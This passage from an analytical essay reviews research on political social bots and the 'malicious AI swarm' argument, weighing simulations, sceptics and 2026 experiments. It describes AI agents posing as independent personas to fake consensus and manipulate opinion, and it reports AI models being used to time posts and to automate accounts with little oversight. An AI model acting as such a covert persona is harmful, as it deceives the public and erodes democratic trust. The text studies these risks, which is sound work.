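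If the two sides start out equal, each should win about half the time without bots, so winning two times in three with their support is a real but limited advantage. The result also depended on how densely connected the network was and where the bots were in it. The most central participant determined the final consensus 60 to 70 percent of the time, whereas real amplifier bots often have few connections outside their own group. A bot network could therefore make up 4 percent of all accounts and still be almost invisible to everyone else.

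Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, applied the same rules of behaviour to networks divided into communities. Minority opinions survived more easily when there were many small communities with few links between them, because people could still find others who agreed. The paper also cites research with real social media users, whose impression of public opinion changed only slightly in response to what they saw online.

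In another simulation, *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs tried to explain how falsehoods from bots could spread quickly even though bots have little contact with people. Oda and colleagues summarise one possible mechanism from this line of research, in which a pushy account alienates its followers while a bot with weak influence keeps them, and they may then pass its views on to their friends. If this happens on real platforms, studying only the people who saw the bot's posts will miss part of its effect.

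These models show that, under certain assumptions, a small number of bots could silence or sway many people, but not that this has happened. To test the silencing effect, researchers would need to know what people privately believe, what they post, and how popular they think their opinion is, before and after the bots start posting.

### Fake trends, news coverage and trust

Inflated view counts can also attract press coverage, which was probably one aim of the Matryoshka videos. An analyst then has to count the readers of that coverage as part of the exposure and find out whether reporters would have written about the videos without the fake views.

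Ulrike Klinger, who co-wrote the disputed study of bots among German parties' followers, warned in an interview with Freie Universität Berlin that bots can fake social majorities and that it is dangerous for journalists and politicians to rely on like counts. If 5,000 fake likes lead a politician to drop the bus lane, they have changed policy even if they persuaded no voters. That effect would not show up in a survey of voters like the one Eady and colleagues used.

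Bot operations can also reduce trust. In ZeMKI's *Cornelius Puschmann on ChatGPT and public communication* (2025), Puschmann argues that political communication loses credibility when people suspect manipulation, and that this encourages cynicism about institutions and the media. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research finding that deepfakes are more likely to erode general trust in elections and media than to change how people feel about one candidate.

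A bot operation can make people suspicious of elections even if it fails. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked. Researchers and journalists who exaggerate the number of bots could therefore contribute to the harm they want to prevent. Their contribution is hard to measure, because trust in elections also depends on what politicians say about them and on who wins.

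### The AI swarm argument

Some researchers expect AI to remove the limits that held back earlier operations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people's responses and to the platform, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms.

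The article's central concern is synthetic consensus. In Millbrook, a swarm might include a cyclist named Carol in a cycling group, a nurse in a parents' group and a shopkeeper on a local business page. Each spends months discussing other things, then comes out against the bus lane for a different reason. A resident who belongs to two of these groups may conclude that even people who usually disagree are against it. Carol's opposition is particularly convincing because cyclists might be expected to support the lane.

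People normally have good reason to take notice when many others agree. If 21 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 83 percent of the time. If one operator controls all 21, their agreement is no better evidence than that operator's opinion. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of bots can make people overestimate the value of such agreement, and that some will then repeat the bots' claim.

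Several parts of a swarm already exist, but no public case appears to combine all five properties:

| Property | What investigators have documented | What is still a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Russia's Meliorator software stored personas with biographies | Thousands of personas that remember people and build trust over months |
| Shared goals, varied content | The 686 accounts that Linvill and Warren found wrote different replies in support of the same candidates | Agents that divide up the work among themselves |
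| Real-time adaptation | A commercial operation had Claude choose when accounts should comment, like or share | Agents that test many versions of a message and spread the most successful |
| Little human oversight | The 686 accounts apparently posted drafts that nobody had read | Agents that change their own strategy over long periods |
| Several platforms | A Chinese team asked ChatGPT for code to automate accounts on several platforms | One group of personas that coordinates its activity across platforms |

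Some advocates of the argument blur this distinction. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay for a general audience, that the danger "is not hypothetical", and they cite the 968 accounts in the Meliorator case. But there is little evidence that those accounts held conversations, let alone adapted as a group. They also cite GoLaxy, to which researchers could confidently attribute only four accounts, and Doublespeed, a company that advertises a way to control thousands of social media accounts. These examples show that people want to build and sell such systems, but not that swarms are already shaping opinion.

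The *Science* article is more careful, presenting its paths to political harm as conditional and more likely where platforms reward engagement and do little to check where it comes from. It also describes trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. Platforms have a financial reason to act if bots drive users away. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Schroeder and colleagues expected people to keep steering swarms in the near term and systems that improve themselves from live feedback to come later.

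### Is the threat exaggerated?

Simon Hegelich, a political scientist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), thinks the danger of social bots is often overestimated. According to TUM's summary of his interview with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, he is more concerned that bots distort people's perception of political debate by making some topics seem more relevant than they are. He sees this as a general problem with how algorithms control social media. On this view, removing every bot would leave much of the problem in place, because ranking systems can also exaggerate the relevance of a topic that only real people are posting about.

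Other sceptics argue that attention is the scarce resource in politics. People already have far more political material than they can read, so an operator who can produce a thousand times as many posts still has to get people to notice them. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of how political consultants, influencers and others use AI, identifies social context as a key bottleneck in getting content to reach people or resonate with them. It also notes that deceptive AI content was less common in the 2024 elections than researchers had expected.

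*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* reports a Wesleyan Media Project finding that nearly $80 million was spent on broadcasting AI-made advertisements in the 2026 American election cycle. AI may have made those advertisements cheap to produce, but campaigns still had to pay television stations to reach an audience. Even messages that reach voters often have little effect. Bail and colleagues cite a review of field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact on voters' choices in general elections at zero.

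Schroeder and colleagues see the Internet Research Agency as limited by human staff who were expensive and slow to adapt, and AI could help remove those limits. Sceptics can reply that the agency already had plenty of posts but reached mainly people who agreed with it, so sending those people more posts would probably have had little effect.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI can change who is exposed. A swarm might do this by joining communities of undecided people and earning their trust, instead of waiting for followers. The bots that Linvill and Warren found came slightly closer to this by replying in threads that already had readers, but they never continued a conversation. Convincing members of many small communities takes time even for software, and their moderators and long-standing members may notice newcomers who share an interest in one subject.

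Sceptics have a weaker case when bots make an opinion look like the majority view. If people mainly notice how many accounts seem to agree, they can get that impression while scrolling, without paying much attention to any one post. Direct evidence is also scarcest on this effect, so neither the warnings nor the reassurances have much support from real campaigns.

### Tests from 2026

Several experiments in 2026 examined parts of the swarm argument. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 British and American participants discuss questions in a group chat with three AI agents. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout, and for others, only one did. For a third group, one agent disagreed at first and the other two joined it one at a time.

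On factual statements, three opposing agents changed opinions fastest and furthest. The changes were smaller and less consistent on questions of value, such as policy preferences. This suggests that a swarm might be more persuasive with a false claim about bus delays than with an argument about whether buses deserve priority over cars. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of agreement among the agents, because three opponents also present more arguments than one.

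When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their original opinion. A swarm of such agents could therefore strengthen the side it opposes, though varied, responsive personas might avoid that reaction, as Schroeder and colleagues fear. Participants were also talking with AI agents in an experiment, and might respond differently to accounts they believed belonged to neighbours.

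AI participants do not necessarily make a group more extreme. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes networks of 25 positions in which participants read their neighbours' statements on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, then revised their own, without knowing whether each neighbour was a person or an AI. In preliminary results, networks that were half AI ended up less polarised than networks of people alone. But nobody had instructed the AI participants to promote one side, so the experiment did not test the effect of a malicious swarm.

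*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that AI agents could influence a group's shared expressions without any special role as mediator. Under some conditions, groups agreed strongly, but on wording that was more abstract and less informative. From outside, such a consensus can look much like one people reached by themselves. The result makes covert influence on a group more plausible, but agreement on wording is weak evidence that bots can change votes.

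In the one major 2026 test of prolonged covert persuasion, eight weeks with a biased AI assistant barely changed opinions on basic income, which supports sceptics of bots' influence. But the assistant spoke to people one-to-one, so the experiment could not test whether many apparently independent voices would have had more effect.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which focuses on Africa, proposes measuring the degree to which an operation has each property of a swarm. It also suggests comparing how centrally coordinated accounts, adaptive groups of agents, and campaigns that combine people with AI affect perceived consensus, trust and political participation. This comparison could show whether adaptation adds to the influence of ordinary coordination.

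Simulations may be a poor substitute for such tests. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulated networks of AI agents may be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave, and hope they will also show how far swarms can persuade people. But *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that language models did not reliably reproduce how people's views changed after reading messages from others. Each of 391 people read three messages about a subject such as universal basic income or weight-loss drugs, and a language model was given that person's profile and used to predict the response. The participants' views changed only slightly, on average towards more balanced positions.
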